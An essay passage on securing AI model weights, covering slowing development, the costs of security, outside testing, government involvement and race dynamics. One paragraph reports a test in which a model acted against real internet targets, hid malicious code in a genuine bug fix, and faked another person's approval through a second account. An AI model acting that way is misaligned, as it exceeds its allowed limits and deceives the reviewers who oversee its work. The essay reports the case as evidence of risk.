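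The other way to have security ready in time is to slow AI development. Anthropic has written that alignment and security must mature "faster than capabilities advance", and gives this as one reason it supports coordinated, verifiable limits on the pace of development. Such limits would require rivals to agree and a way to verify that they comply. Without limits, each company is tempted to train its next model before finishing the security work.

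Early 2027 is also only the earliest plausible date for automated research. If it takes until 2030, the companies would finish the same security plans with a year or more to spare. People who agree on how long the security work will take may therefore still disagree about whether the companies can improve in time, because they expect automated research at different dates.

### What more security would cost

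Rosen says better protection would mean isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and giving fewer employees access to sensitive information. All three measures would slow research, so a company that adopts them when its competitors don't may fall behind.

In its February risk report, Anthropic gave a related reason for staying competitive. It argued that only a company at the frontier can work out how to implement good security practices cheaply enough for others to copy, and that legislators are more likely to require practices that already work somewhere. The argument has some merit, because a control that no working laboratory has tried is easy to dismiss as impractical. But it is also very convenient for a company that wants to stay at the frontier, since it could justify putting off almost any expensive measure. Anthropic says it doesn't see its position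 as something to preserve "at all costs", but it has not said what sacrifices would be too great.

Tighter security can also reduce outside scrutiny. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times, and in ten of the runs a model acted against real targets on the live internet. In the most serious case, the model hid a malicious program inside a genuine bug fix for an open-source project, then used a second account to fake another person's approval of the change. According to rud.is, Anthropic raised its official estimate of the risk from misaligned models largely because of these tests. Anthropic might not have done so if the institute had lacked access.

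In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the two companies would not let the institute test their new models. Whatever the reason in that case, a company can always say that every outside tester is one more person who might leak. Dividing a project into compartments also reduces scrutiny inside the company, because an engineer who sees only one part is less likely to notice that the whole is dangerous. One answer is to bring a few vetted testers into the secure area and let them publish their conclusions but not the technical details. This is less convenient for the company and adds a small risk, but it is hard to see why a company that trusts hundreds of its own employees could not trust a few testers as well.

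The talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* concludes that government involvement is probably necessary but brings risks. An agency that guards a very capable model will learn what the model can do, and may want to use it for surveillance or war. A company that depends on the agency for protection would find it awkward to refuse. Secrecy rules could then keep courts, legislators and the public from finding out. Congress could reduce the danger by letting agencies test and advise the companies without controlling the models, although intelligence agencies tend to seek as much access as they can get.

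Government help wouldn't guarantee success either. The CIA had far more practice at keeping secrets than any AI company has, and an employee still stole its hacking tools.

Some people also worry that secure weights would make winning an AI race more attractive. Suppose a company can gain a 12-month lead by taking risks with safety. If there is a 50% chance that someone immediately steals the model and wipes out the lead, the expected gain is only six months. If better security cuts that chance to 5%, the expected gain is more than 11 months, which would give the company and the government behind it almost twice as much reason to rush.

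But a lead that nobody can steal also lets a careful company slow down. A company with a 12-month lead can spend three months on safety tests and still be in first place. If its weights leak in the first week, a less careful rival has the same model and can skip the tests. Which effect is larger depends on how the leader uses its lead, and a company under pressure from investors may not use it for testing.

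A rival government that can no longer steal the leading model has fewer peaceful ways to keep up. It might spend more on its own research, negotiate, or try to sabotage the leader's training runs or data centres. A company that succeeds in protecting its weights from theft may therefore have to prepare for sabotage.
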